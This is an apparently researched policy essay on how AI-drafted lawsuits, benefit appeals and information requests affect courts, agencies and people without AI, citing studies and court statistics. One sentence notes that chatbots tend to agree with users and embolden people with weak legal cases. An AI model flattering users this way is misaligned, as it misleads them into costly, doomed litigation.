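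The Stanford team started with nearly 1,000 filings that AI had certainly helped to write, because judges had found invented citations in them. They then estimated how many new complaints were more like these filings than like complaints from before ChatGPT. By this measure, AI had helped to write over a third of the 2026 complaints they examined from Santa Clara, compared with almost none in 2022. The figure was similar in San Francisco, and it leaves out debt collection cases, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026).

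People who leave invented cases in a court filing are probably careless users of AI. The method may miss people who rewrite a chatbot's draft in their own words, and the researchers call their estimates conservative.

People without lawyers used AI much more than lawyers did. Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026) reports that 72% of self-represented complaints in Santa Clara showed signs of AI in 2026, up from 19% in 2024. About a third of lawyers' complaints did. Lawyers still probably wrote most of the AI-assisted complaints. If 37% of all complaints showed signs of AI, for example, self-represented people filed only about a tenth of all complaints, and lawyers filed about four-fifths of those with signs of AI. Santa Clara County is the center of Silicon Valley, so AI may have spread more slowly in other courts.

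### Who the new litigants are

Cohen-Sasson provides the best evidence on who uses AI to sue. The study covers 12,842 complaints that self-represented plaintiffs filed between 2018 and 2025, in civil rights cases and a mixed category called "other statutory". It flags complaints with a high combined score on three features of chatbot prose: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse, and a varied vocabulary. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also score highly, so the useful measure is the rise in the share flagged after its release. That share rose by 13.9 percentage points among complaints that people wrote freely and 4.3 points among those on court forms.

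The comparisons below are between flagged and unflagged complaints that people wrote freely after ChatGPT's release. Both groups include some misclassified complaints, because a few people naturally write like a chatbot and others edit a chatbot's draft until it no longer sounds like one. If those errors are random, the real differences are larger than the measured ones.

First-time filers brought 79.4% of the flagged complaints and 70.2% of the unflagged ones. "First-time" means that the plaintiff's name had not appeared earlier in the sample, so some may have sued before in another court or over another kind of dispute. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that AI mainly helps a few habitual litigants sue more often. It also supports the levelling argument, because many of these plaintiffs seem to be new to this kind of litigation.

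Fee waivers give the best clue about income. A federal lawsuit costs $405 to file, and a court can waive this for a plaintiff who swears that she can't afford it. The share of self-represented cases with a waiver fell from 42.3% before ChatGPT to 35.9% after it. Combining these shares with the quarterly counts gives a fuller picture:

| Self-represented cases per quarter | Before ChatGPT | After | Increase |
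|---|---|---|---|
| With a fee waiver | 1,756 | 2,306 | 31% |
| Without one | 2,396 | 4,117 | 72% |

More poor people went to court than before, but the number of people who paid the fee grew more than twice as fast. Only about a quarter of the additional cases came with a fee waiver, so most of the new access to the courts went to people with a little more money.

Flagged complaints had a waiver slightly more often than unflagged ones (27.3% against 24.4%), but the difference could easily be chance. So AI users don't appear to be richer than other self-represented plaintiffs, or clearly poorer. But a waiver is a crude measure of income. A cashier who earns a little too much to get one pays the same $405 as a surgeon, and some people may not know they can ask. The mix of cases also changed, which could affect the share with waivers even if the people in each kind of case stayed the same.

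One of the new litigants is Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager at Google who sued four universities for racial discrimination after they rejected his son. Zhong told Law360 Pulse that he had approached about 80 lawyers and legal organizations without finding one to take the cases. He and his son used AI to draft the complaints instead, and later partly defeated a university's attempt to have one suit dismissed. Zhong speaks English as a second language and has no legal training, so he needed help, but he also has technical skills that most people without lawyers lack. His case fits both the levelling argument, because he is a new entrant, and the head-start argument, because he is an advantaged early user.

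Women may make up a larger share of AI users than of other self-represented plaintiffs. Judging by first names, they filed 19.7% of flagged complaints and 15.0% of unflagged ones, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

### How cases with AI-drafted complaints end

AI-flagged complaints looked more professional and did worse in court.

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
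| Case ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Court dismissed the case | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Plaintiff won, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The win rates are almost useless for judging AI. They come from 3 wins in 47 judgments in flagged cases and 28 wins in 333 judgments in unflagged ones. Three wins in 47 is consistent with a true rate from about 1% to 18%. AI could have doubled or halved these plaintiffs' chances, and the study could not have detected it.

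The dismissal rates come from over 2,300 finished cases, so the gap is less likely to be due to chance. But timing may account for part of it. AI writing became more common every year, so the flagged complaints are newer on average. A newer case can be in the data only if it ended quickly, and many quick endings are dismissals. Many recent cases are still pending, as Cohen-Sasson acknowledges, and the gap could shrink as they finish.

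If the gap is real, it may have several causes. Federal judges want facts that make a claim plausible, and a chatbot can add citations more easily than it can find out what happened to the plaintiff at work. AI also removes the effort that used to discourage people with weak cases. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, so a person with a weak case may come away more confident, whereas a lawyer would have warned her.

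These explanations have different implications. Suppose that 100 people would have sued anyway, and that courts would have dismissed 54 of their cases. AI now brings in 50 more people with weaker claims, and courts dismiss 38 of those. The dismissal rate rises to

(54 + 38) ÷ 150 = 61%

although AI harmed nobody's case. If instead AI led people with good claims to bury the facts under citations, it would have made them worse off. The study can't separate the two.

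Lawyers for defendants say they have seen good claims fail. James Tyminski, an Ohio lawyer, described a plaintiff who filed five or six very long amended complaints, which he believes AI helped to write. The court struck most of them and then dismissed her case. Tyminski told Law360 Pulse that she would have recovered something with a lawyer. He represents her opponent, so he has little reason to exaggerate the strength of her claim, but this is only one case.

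Employment cases show how hard it is to win without a lawyer, with or without AI. Self-represented plaintiffs filed over 16% of federal employment suits in 2025, up from under 10% in 2021, according to figures from the legal analytics company Lex Machina in New England Biz Law Update (2026). They settled far less often than other plaintiffs. *AI fuels rise in pro se employment lawsuits, report finds* (2026) reports from the same data that they lost more than 40 cases for every one they won when courts decided on the merits.

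### Invented citations

A language model can produce a convincing citation to a case that never existed. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* distinguishes this from subtler mistakes, such as misquoting a case or citing a real one that doesn't support the point. Anyone with a legal database can check whether a case exists. But someone has to read the opinion to notice that a model has misdescribed it, and a person without legal training may not understand it.

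Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a worldwide count of cases in which courts caught such errors. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* gives an early total of 712 decisions, about 90% of them from 2025. By April 2026 the count had passed 1,200, including about 800 from US courts, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). Charlotin had recently recorded ten cases from ten different courts in one day.

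These totals include lawyers and people without lawyers, so they don't show which group makes the mistake more often. People without lawyers have less access to legal databases and less training in checking sources, which probably makes them more likely to miss an invented case.

Detected cases are still rare compared with the number of lawsuits. The Law Reporters' *Justice by Chatbot?* puts the number of US reprimands at nearly 1,000. Even if every one of them had gone to a self-represented person in a federal case filed in fiscal 2025, the rate would be only

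1,000 ÷ 41,490 = 2.4%

The real rate of detected cases must be lower, because the count covers several years and includes lawyers and state courts. But nobody knows how many invented citations judges and opponents miss, or how many cases end before anyone checks.

Courts have responded with reprimands, fines and orders to disclose the use of AI. Lawyers have received the largest penalties. A federal court ordered one in Oregon to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs. In Georgia, Judge Marc Treadwell ordered a self-represented litigant to disclose any use of AI and to verify that filings were accurate. Judges are supposed to read self-represented people's filings generously and overlook technical defects, and they may also be more lenient about false citations. For a plaintiff with a good claim, the damage to her credibility could be worse than a fine.

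Better models and tools that look up each case should make invented citations less common. Dan Ho, a Stanford law professor who worked on the state-court study, also worries about arguments that cite real cases but shouldn't persuade anyone. But he told Focal News that AI could improve complaints by people who would otherwise have little access to legal knowledge.

### Drafting, being heard and getting a remedy

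Using AI in court can help a person draft a complaint, be heard, or win a remedy, such as money or a court order. To be heard, she needs a judge to consider what happened to her, or at least an opponent who has to respond.

AI has clearly made drafting easier, but the evidence is mixed on whether it helps people get heard in court. According to *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026), Judge Braswell and many other judges find cases easier to rule on when self-represented people have had help from AI. A judge can respond to a clear claim more easily than to ten handwritten pages in which the plaintiff never says what they want. But *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs* (Colbert, 2026) reports that a firm defending such cases saw filings that looked more and more professional but remained legally unsound. Flagged complaints also ended more often before the defendant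 answered, so the people who filed them were less likely to get a written response.

A woman who sues over $3,000 in unpaid wages mainly wants the money, but being heard has some value even if she loses. Researchers on access to justice have long argued that taking part in a legal process matters to people's dignity and their sense that the process was fair.

Responding to a lawsuit can save a defendant a lot of money, because a person who doesn't respond usually loses by default, even if the claim is wrong. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted a default judgment. In 4% of them, major defects should have prevented any judgment, and in another 10% the amount should have been smaller. A defendant who used a free chatbot to write a one-page answer might have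 avoided paying. The federal studies cover few such cases, and the Stanford study left out debt collection, so the people with perhaps the most to gain from AI in court are largely missing from the evidence.

The American Arbitration Association's *Winning in Court with AI* describes a self-represented litigant in California who used only AI tools to overturn a $55,000 judgment on appeal. Successes like this are more likely to become known than the thousands of dismissals, so they show that people can win this way but not that they usually do.

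### Whether more people win

Cohen-Sasson points out that if more people sue and the win rate stays the same, more people win. In a related argument, the Georgetown reply argues that Shah and Levy should have paid less attention to the burden on courts and more to their own finding that self-represented people are losing less often and settling more often than before.

Shah and Levy's figures cover self-represented cases that ended within 180 days of filing, so that recent cases have had as much time to finish as older ones.

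| Outcome, per quarter | Before AI | Second quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All cases ended | about 2,000 | over 4,000 |
| Settled | about 390 | over 900 |
| Dismissed by a judge | about 1,200 | over 2,500 |
| Won by the self-represented side | under 20 | about 40 at most |

So the argument holds for settlements. There were at least 510 more per quarter, along with about 1,300 more dismissals. The argument matters much less for court victories, because with a win rate below 1%, even doubling the number of cases adds few winners.

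The claim that people lose less often is weaker. Losses fell from 19% to 13% of finished cases, but dismissals rose from 60% to 63%, and a plaintiff whose case is dismissed has also lost. Some of the change may reflect the shift toward plaintiffs, as defendants' share of self-represented cases fell from about 19% to 9%. When a court rules against a defendant, it enters a judgment, which counts as a loss, but it can reject a plaintiff's complaint by dismissing it, which is counted separately.

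Whether the additional settlements are a gain also depends on what those people would have done without AI. Suppose that half of all switchers would have settled just as quickly if they had kept a lawyer. If all the 2,000 or so additional cases came from new entrants, 510 more people per quarter got a settlement. If 45% came from switchers, the highest share that the filing counts suggested, the increase was only

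510 − 0.5 × 0.45 × 2,000 = 60

and if slightly more than half were switchers, fewer people settled than would have done without AI. The switchers also saved their lawyers' fees, so some would be better off even with a smaller settlement.

A new entrant gains only if the settlement is worth enough. About one in four of the additional cases settled. If each person paid the $405 fee and spent time worth $200, an average settlement would have to be worth about

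4 × $605 = $2,420

for new entrants to break even. That doesn't seem very much for an employment or civil rights claim, so they may well have come out ahead on average. But Shah and Levy don't report what the settlements were worth, and a company might offer a few hundred dollars to get rid of a case. Three in four of the new litigants would have got nothing and lost $605 each, or $200 if the court waived the fee.

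AI may also have made cases more work for each side. The average self-represented case now has 23.3 entries in the court's log of filings and orders in its first 180 days, up from 16.9. The rise was smaller in cases with lawyers. If every motion brings a long reply, a plaintiff may spend far more than $200 worth of time before she settles.

To settle the question, researchers would need to know who used AI, whether those people would otherwise have hired a lawyer or not gone to court at all, and how much money they received after fees and penalties. They would also have to follow the cases until nearly all had ended. Courts could ask people about their AI use and income when they file, though some plaintiffs might not admit to using a chatbot if they feared a judge would hold it against them. The most convincing test would be a randomized trial, run at a court's help desk, that includes people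 still deciding whether to sue.

Stanford University (2026) describes a project that could fill part of the gap for defendants. Its researchers will work with the Los Angeles Superior Court, the largest trial court in the country, to test ways to give people without lawyers a fairer chance in eviction and debt cases. Outcomes in these cases are easy to measure, such as whether a tenant keeps her home.

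## What happens to people who have no AI help

AI help can leave people who don't use it worse off, because they share courts, benefit offices and budgets with people who do. In Germany's social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, urgent cases rose by 47% in 2025, and many judges blame AI. At least one of these courts still got faster that year. Governments' reactions may do more harm than the surge, since a new fee can stop people who write their own claims from filing while AI users continue to file.

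### Queues, budgets and disputes

Take an invented office that decides 100 benefit appeals a week, in the order they arrive. It receives 100 a week and has 1,000 waiting, so a new appeal takes 10 weeks. AI then brings in 20 more a week. After 50 weeks, 2,000 appeals are waiting, and a woman who writes hers by hand waits

2,000 ÷ 100 = 20 weeks

If the office owes her $150 a week, she has to pay the rent for 10 more weeks without that money, even if she eventually gets all of it.

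She waits even longer if the AI users' appeals go first. If the 20 additional appeals all ask for an urgent decision, the office has time for only 80 ordinary ones a week. She then waits 2,000 ÷ 80 = 25 weeks, while the AI users hear back within days. If each urgent appeal also takes twice the usual time because of its length, the office decides only 60 ordinary ones a week. The ordinary backlog reaches 3,000, and she waits 50 weeks. But if the office had hired enough staff at the start to decide 120 ordinary appeals a week, her wait would have fallen to just over eight weeks.

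A fixed budget has a similar effect. Suppose a city divides $1 million in emergency rent aid equally among eligible claimants. With 1,000 claimants, each gets $1,000. If AI brings in 250 more, each gets $800, and the newcomers' $200,000 comes from the original 1,000. If the city instead pays people in order of application until the money runs out, people whose agents apply on the opening morning have an advantage.

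Most large benefits, including the EITC, don't work this way. But governments often budget on the assumption that many people won't claim them. Schmitz and colleagues give the example of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which bases its benefit budgets on past take-up. If AI raised take-up well above that level, the government might cut payments or narrow eligibility, and people who had never used AI would lose money too.

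In a dispute, one side gains what the other loses, so if a landlord's AI agent finds a good argument for keeping $600 of a deposit, the tenant loses $600.

People without AI can also benefit from other people's use of it. If a hundred AI-assisted appeals reveal that an agency has been miscalculating housing costs, the agency may correct the mistake for everyone.

### Burdens as a filter

Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) argued in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* that a burden can direct aid to the people who need it most. Suppose a government can't tell who is poor, and gives $30 worth of food to anyone who stands in line for two hours. Someone who could earn $25 an hour would lose $50 in wages by waiting, so he stays away. Someone who could earn $8 an hour would lose only $16, so she comes. The line wastes her time, but the government can give her more by using the food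 he would have taken.

An experiment in Indonesia supports the argument. In *Self-Targeting*, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2016) compared villages where households had to apply for cash aid with villages where the government automatically enrolled those who passed the same asset test. Recipients were substantially poorer where people had to apply, largely because better-off people expected to fail the test and didn't apply. Making it even harder to apply did not improve the targeting further.

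*Take-up and Targeting* (Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2019) studied older people in Pennsylvania who were probably eligible for food stamps but did not receive them. Information and help with the application raised enrollment from 6% to 18%. The people who enrolled because of the help had higher incomes and were less sick than those who enrolled without it. The IRS letters to non-filers had a similar result, since the people who filed because of them were owed only about a third of the usual credit.

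Burdens such as long lines and forms also filter out people with the least time, skill or health. A retired man may easily be able to wait two hours in line, while a single mother may have to miss a shift to do it. Long forms are hardest for people who read poorly or are ill, and those problems are often why they need the money.

*Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) provides strong evidence that losing help with applications can keep eligible people from getting benefits. After the US Social Security Administration closed local offices that helped people apply for disability benefits, the number of recipients in the surrounding areas fell by 16%, but applications fell by only 10%, so the closures kept out a disproportionate number of people who would have qualified. People with little education were among those most affected. Crowding at the neighboring offices seemed to matter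 more than the longer journey.

The results differ partly because the burdens differed. In Indonesia, applying was fairly easy, and people stayed away mainly because they expected to be refused. A disability claim requires medical records and persistence, which a sick person may lack. Aid is therefore better targeted when applicants have to consider whether they qualify than when they have to cope with difficult paperwork.

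AI changes who gets through the filter, because it removes the burden for some people and not others. Take 100 eligible people in great need and 100 in less need. Suppose that paperwork keeps out 40 of the people in great need and 70 of the others, so 60 and 30 of them claim. AI then removes the paperwork for 41% of those in great need and 49% of the others, the shares of lower- and middle-income adults who used chatbots in the Pew survey. The number of claimants rises to

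great need: 60 + 0.41 × 40 = 76

less need: 30 + 0.49 × 70 = 64

The share of claimants in great need falls from 67% to 54%, close to the 50% it would be with no paperwork. Yet the paperwork still keeps out 24 people in great need. If the budget is fixed, people in great need also receive a smaller part of it than before, even though more of them claim.

The example assumes that people deterred by paperwork are as likely to use AI as anyone else. They are probably less likely to, because someone who struggles with a long form may also struggle to explain her situation to a chatbot. And a better-off person who never applied because he expected to be refused might let an agent apply just in case.

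### How Schmitz and colleagues found 84 surges

A study by Schmitz and colleagues, published in August 2026, provides the broadest evidence so far that AI is adding to the demands on governments. It covered 13 areas of government, such as benefits, taxes and courts, in 12 countries. A language model with web search suggested services to investigate for each area in each country, for a total of 2,288 services. Models then gathered evidence on each service, and a person reviewed every case before including or rejecting it.

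A case had to meet three conditions:

- AI could plausibly make the service easier to use, for instance by writing a complaint that people can submit online.
- There was evidence that the number or the nature of requests had changed.
- The government, or a credible outside source such as an established newspaper, had attributed the change to AI.

Fewer than one service in 20 met all three criteria, mostly because nobody had publicly blamed AI. Officials blamed AI in 58 of the 84 cases, and only outside sources did in the other 26. Requests had become longer or more complex in 76 cases and more numerous in 50, including 42 where both happened.

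The study can't show that AI caused the surges, and Schmitz and colleagues don't claim that it does. They included only services where someone had already blamed AI, so they had no similar services without AI use for comparison. Only 25 of the cases have figures for requests over time, and in some of these the increase began before ChatGPT. They argue that any other explanation would require many sources to have made the same mistake independently. That is reasonable, but the sources may not be very independent. An official who has read about AI in other courts may be quick to see it in her own, and she may find it easier to blame a backlog on AI than on bad management.

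Governments had reacted explicitly to the surges in 56% of cases, usually in small ways.

| Reaction | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI tools | 25% | Brazil tries to detect AI-generated medical certificates in claims for disability benefit |
| Adding friction | 17% | Japan blocked comments on its energy plan from certain internet addresses |
| Redesigning the service | 15% | South Korea introduced a way to check whether case numbers in court documents are genuine |

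Friction means fees, identity checks, in-person visits or limits that make a service harder to use. Governments can add it quickly, while redesigning a service can take years. Schmitz and colleagues expect friction to be enough to keep most services from breaking down, but they cite research finding that it disproportionately deters people who are poorer or less comfortable with technology.

### Urgent cases in German social courts

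A German who thinks the state has wrongly refused her a wheelchair or parental allowance can sue in a social court without a lawyer, usually at no cost. If she can't wait, she can ask for an urgent decision. Walsroder Zeitung's *Sozialgerichte* (2026) cites a survey by a journal for judges that found 10% more ordinary suits and 47% more urgent cases in 2025. Judges in several cities say they see more AI-written documents, but the courts don't count them. In Saxony, filings run up to 300 pages, according to Die Sachsen News' *Bericht* (2026), and Schmitz and colleagues mention some that exceed 4,000 pages.

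*Justiz im Wandel* (2026), by the Richterbund Hessen, the judges' association in the state of Hesse, describes how AI-assisted lawsuits delay other people's cases. Plaintiffs who use AI almost always ask for an urgent decision, so their cases move ahead of ordinary suits that have been pending for longer. Some of the delayed suits concern money that people need to live on. A judge can't simply throw out a long, confused document, because social courts are supposed to work out what the plaintiff wants and help her ask for it. The association believes that most AI-assisted cases are currently unfounded. In an interview in Rath's *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht* (2026), the president of the Federal Social Court warned that such cases could block the justice system.

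Waiting times look less alarming. Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026) largely attributes a sudden increase in urgent cases to AI, yet the court's average case took 13.65 months in 2025, down from 14.8 the year before. Sozialgericht Detmold's *Geschäftsentwicklung des Sozialgerichts Detmold im Jahr 2025* reports that filings rose by 11%, but the court finished more cases than it received and its backlog shrank slightly. Averages can hide delays because they count only finished cases. Still, if AI users were greatly delaying everyone else's cases, these courts' figures would probably show some sign of it.

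Both courts are in North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state, where the overall picture is worse. Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026) gives these figures for ordinary suits:

| Year | New suits | Suits completed | Backlog at year's end | Backlog ÷ completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 89,384 | 77,475 | 100,739 | 15.6 months |
| 2024 | 60,671 | 66,029 | 81,219 | 14.8 months |
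| 2025 | 66,308 | 62,755 | 84,702 | 16.2 months |

The last column is a rough estimate of how long a new suit would wait. It rose by almost a month and a half in 2025, mainly because the courts completed fewer suits than in 2024. If they had completed as many, the backlog would barely have grown, even with the additional suits. Judges may have completed fewer ordinary suits because urgent cases took up their time, as the Hessian judges describe. But completions had been falling every year since 2019, so there may be another cause, such as fewer staff. New suits were also still far below their 2018 level.

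The surge also has possible explanations other than AI. *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (Sell, 2026) reports figures from groups that support benefit claimants. From January to July 2026, objections to decisions by job centers, the offices that pay basic income support, rose by 31% over the same months of 2025. Suits rose by 19% and urgent court cases by 125%. The groups point to growing hardship and harsher decisions by the job centers. Someone who has just lost her rent money needs an urgent decision with or without a chatbot's help. As with the rise in US federal lawsuits, the suspected causes affected the whole country, so they are difficult to separate.

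Many of the objections were justified. In 2025, between a quarter and a third of completed objections succeeded at least in part, 51% of them because of errors or omissions by the job centers. People filed about half a million objections that year. If the job centers completed roughly as many, they had to correct between 64,000 and 85,000 of their own mistakes. These figures cover people with and without AI, but they show that the agencies' mistakes cause some of the additional work.

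In Saxony, plaintiffs won 21.2% of the suits that judges decided in 2025, down from 23.4% in 2024, according to Medienservice Sachsen. The drop could partly reflect weaker claims among the new cases, but most of it continues an older trend, since the rate had already fallen by about 1.5 points a year since 2022. The win rate also excludes 1,403 suits in which the agency conceded.

Some of the plaintiffs probably had nobody else to ask. There are 1,619 specialist lawyers in social law, compared with 11,314 in employment law, according to a parliamentary question published by the Bundestag (2026). A claimants' advocate quoted by Sell says a lawyer receives 42 euros for giving advice under a state scheme for people with low incomes.

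State justice ministers discussed AI-generated urgent applications in November 2026 and want measures against them, possibly including a "protective fee" (taz, 2026). Schebitz (2026), in *Justizministerkonferenz 2026*, explains that the ministers' resolutions are not binding, though the federal justice ministry often follows them. To charge a fee only for AI-written applications, courts would have to recognize them. The Stanford study found that AI detectors are unreliable on court papers, so a court might easily charge someone who had written their own application.

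In June, a group of judges proposed a better option: letting people file cases in the social courts online, with help for those who need it (NRV, 2026). A form that asks what the agency refused and when would give the judge the main facts without 300 pages of argument. Unlike a fee, it would also help people who don't use AI.

### Information requests in Australia

In 2025 Australia's federal government proposed bringing back an application fee for freedom of information requests, which people use to ask for official documents, citing a wave of AI-generated requests. The country had abolished the fee in 2010. The bill would also have banned anonymous requests and let agencies refuse those that would take more than 40 hours to process. Opposition and independent members of parliament called the changes undemocratic, according to a Guardian article that Schmitz and colleagues cite.

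Under the plan, people asking for their own personal information would not have had to pay the fee. That would have protected someone who needed her benefits file for an appeal. But a tenants' group that wanted inspection reports on public housing would have had to pay, whether or not it used AI. The ban on anonymous requests is better aimed at automated requests than the fee is, though it could also discourage a public employee who suspects wrongdoing.

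A limit on the number of requests per person would affect ordinary users much less than a fee would, because most of them make only one request. Schmitz and colleagues recommend digital identity systems partly because a government can enforce such a limit only if it knows who is asking. People who lack identity documents would then need another way to make requests.

### How a fee can leave late users worse off

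A fee or an in-person check can make people worse off than before anyone had AI. Suppose a claim has a 30% chance of winning $1,000, so it is worth $300 on average. Writing it by hand takes $100 worth of time and worry, and with AI it takes $10 worth. After a surge in claims, the court introduces a $150 fee and an identity check at its office, which costs each person $60 in bus fares and lost wages.

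| | Before AI | After the surge, without AI | After the surge, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value of the claim | $300 | $300 | $300 |
| Writing it | −$100 | −$100 | −$10 |
| Fee and identity check | $0 | −$210 | −$210 |
| **Gain** | **$200** | **−$10** | **$80** |

The person without AI is now better off giving up, while AI users keep filing. If she starts using AI later, she gains $80, still less than the $200 she could have gained before AI existed. Someone who used AI before the fee began gained $290.

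The fee would deter weak claims, such as an AI user's claim with only a 10% chance of winning, so the people who still file would get an answer sooner. The court could refund the fee to people who win and still keep much of this benefit. The fee would then cost the person without AI 0.7 × $150 = $105 on average, and she would gain $35 by filing. Waiving it for people on low incomes would help more, provided the waiver did not require another long form.

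In the example, the identity check costs everyone $60, but a real check would be much harder for someone who uses a wheelchair or can't leave a sick child.

Private companies can add friction too. Pattison and colleagues describe how websites ban users' agents in their terms of service and block them or degrade their access, often in secret. In a lawsuit between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, a US court has been moving toward a rule that an agent needs the website's permission as well as its user's. Under such a rule, a bank could use AI to handle disputes over its charges while refusing to deal with its customers' agents.

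### Organizations that use AI first

Companies have good reasons to start early, because they handle the same kind of dispute thousands of times and can spread the cost of a system over all of them. The best-documented examples use older automation than today's agents.

UnitedHealthcare, which runs private plans under Medicare, refused 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022, according to *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by a US Senate subcommittee. The company was automating more of its reviews at the time, but that doesn't prove automation caused the increase. KFF, a health policy research organization, found that people in private Medicare plans appealed only about 10% of refusals in 2022, and that insurers at least partly reversed 83% of the refusals people appealed. The refusals that patients didn't appeal were probably harder to overturn on average,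 but many patients must have gone without care they were entitled to. AI could help them a great deal by drafting appeals. If only some patients use it, insurers could continue to save money by refusing care to the rest.

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *How Good Is AI at Twisting Arms?* that AI callers were substantially worse than human ones at getting borrowers to pay overdue debts. Borrowers whom AI called first had still repaid slightly less a year later. But cheap AI calls or AI-drafted lawsuits can make it worthwhile for collectors to pursue debts that were once too small. That would mean more cases against people who don't respond, and the audit of default judgments in Los Angeles found that courts sometimes order such people to pay money they don't owe.

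In 2024, the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, alleging that it used their private data to help them avoid competing. The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that such software cost tenants in the affected buildings an average of $70 a month. An individual tenant with a chatbot can't do much about this, because other nearby landlords may be using the same software.

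Claims companies and law firms act for individuals, but they can also crowd out people who handle their own cases. In June 2026, Germany's state justice ministers asked for lower lawyers' fees in mass civil lawsuits, to reflect how much less work each document now takes (Justizministerkonferenz (2026)). In the Netherlands, companies objected to property valuations on behalf of homeowners, and a reform stopped them from collecting fees on certain types of objection. Schmitz and colleagues count this reform as friction, but it is unusually well targeted because homeowners can still object for themselves.

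Individuals also use AI against organizations. Briggett, in *AI-Fueled Pro Se Suits Pose Rising Risk For Lenders*, warns that borrowers' AI-assisted filings can complicate and prolong loan collection. In *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain*, lawyers for mortgage companies told Lee (2026) that many such lawsuits contain invented citations and discredited arguments. A delay may matter a lot to a family facing foreclosure, even if the family loses the case. But if delays become common, lenders might charge all borrowers more to cover the cost.

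### Bargaining with a stronger agent

Experiments suggest that a weaker agent can cost its user money. In Anthropic's Project Deal, when the seller had the stronger model, buyers with the weaker one paid about 30% more on average than buyers with the stronger one, although the two sets of deals may not have involved the same items. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), AI models bargained with each other as shoppers and merchants. Different models got significantly different results for their users, and some overspent or accepted unreasonable deals. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, but a company could still pay for a better one than its customers use.

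Every buyer and seller in both experiments had an agent, so the results don't show what happens to a person without one. She might do worse than someone with a weak agent, because she has limited time and patience for negotiating with a company's software. Or she might do better, because she can walk away from a deal that a weak agent would accept.

Prices also depend on what other customers do. If a phone company finds that customers with agents always ask for a discount, it can raise its standard price and give the discount only to them. Customers without agents would then pay more. But if most customers' agents switch to the cheapest company, companies may have to cut the standard price, and customers without agents would pay less without doing anything.

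## How governments have regulated helpers and offered free alternatives

On September 30, 2026, the US Senate passed a bill that would set minimum standards for paid tax preparers, 20 years after GAO's undercover customers first found serious errors at preparers' offices. Free help has existed for longer but reaches few people. Direct File, the government's own filing tool, lasted two seasons and handled about 0.2% of returns in the busier one. Rules on AI help are coming sooner, but most of them bind professionals who use AI rather than the companies that offer it to the public.

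### Early attempts to set standards for preparers

The National Taxpayer Advocate, who heads the Taxpayer Advocate Service, first proposed minimum standards for tax return preparers in 2002. According to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *The TAS Act Strikes a Reasonable Balance on Return Preparer Oversight* (2025), the Senate Finance Committee approved the idea twice and the full Senate once, but no bill became law.

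The IRS then tried to act without Congress. It announced a plan in 2010 and issued rules in 2011 that required preparers to register, pass a competency test and take regular courses. The rules mattered most to preparers without credentials, since lawyers and accountants already had licenses.

Accountants had mixed feelings about the plan. The Wandering Tax Pro's *IRS Return Preparer Review Part II* (2010), a post by a non-credentialed preparer, reports that the president of the American Institute of CPAs expected better compliance but worried about a new certificate "based on limited qualifications". Customers might have mistaken its holders for accountants. Accountants also had a commercial reason to worry. The blogger had once told a student that the difference between a certified public accountant's return and one of his own was about $100 in price.

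Three independent tax preparers sued the IRS in *Loving v. IRS*. The IRS had relied on an old law that lets the Treasury regulate people who represent others before it, but the courts decided that filling in a return is not representation. On February 11, 2014, a federal appeals court ruled that the IRS had no authority to write the rules, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *GAO Paid Tax Preparers More Likely to Err Than You* (2014). The testing program had been running for less than two years, so nobody learned much about whether it worked.

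Two months after the ruling, the Tax Institute at H&R Block (2014) argued for minimum standards for the almost 400,000 preparers who did not have to meet any. A chain that already trains its staff loses little from a training requirement, while a competitor who works alone has to pay for courses and miss work to attend them.

Small preparers, the main opponents, argued that a test would exclude competent people who test poorly, and that their customers would lose affordable help. According to the blog Don't Mess With Taxes, other opponents say the market already deals with bad preparers. That argument is weak for the mistakes GAO found. Most of them made the refund too large, so customers had no reason to switch preparers unless the IRS wrote to them.

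### The bill before the House

The current attempt is the Taxpayer Assistance and Service Act, or TAS Act. Its sponsors, the Finance Committee's Republican chairman and senior Democrat, published a draft in January 2025 that left out the test. Under the draft, anyone with a preparer's identification number would have to take yearly courses, avoid a pattern of errors and not mislead clients. The IRS could charge preparers who broke these rules $1,000 per violation and suspend or revoke their numbers. Erin Collins, the National Taxpayer Advocate, wanted somewhat stronger standards but concluded that only a lighter plan could pass.

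The power to revoke a preparer's number could matter more than the fine, because the IRS can reject a number automatically but collects only a small part of the penalties it charges. The risk is that a banned preparer could keep working as a ghost preparer, leaving the number off returns. Leddy reports that four of the 25 returns from the Center for Taxpayer Rights' undercover visits had no number. GAO lists the current penalty for omitting it as $65 per return. The draft would raise that to $250, which is still less than many preparers charge for one return. Deliberate misuse of a number could also bring a prison sentence.

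The sponsors introduced the bill in February 2026, and the Finance Committee approved it on July 30 by 26 votes to 1. Roll Call's *IRS modernization bill approved by Senate panel* (2026) reports that Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, cast the only vote against it. Cohn's *Senate committee drafts wide-ranging tax administration bill* (2026) reports that the bill still included continuing education for unlicensed preparers in July.

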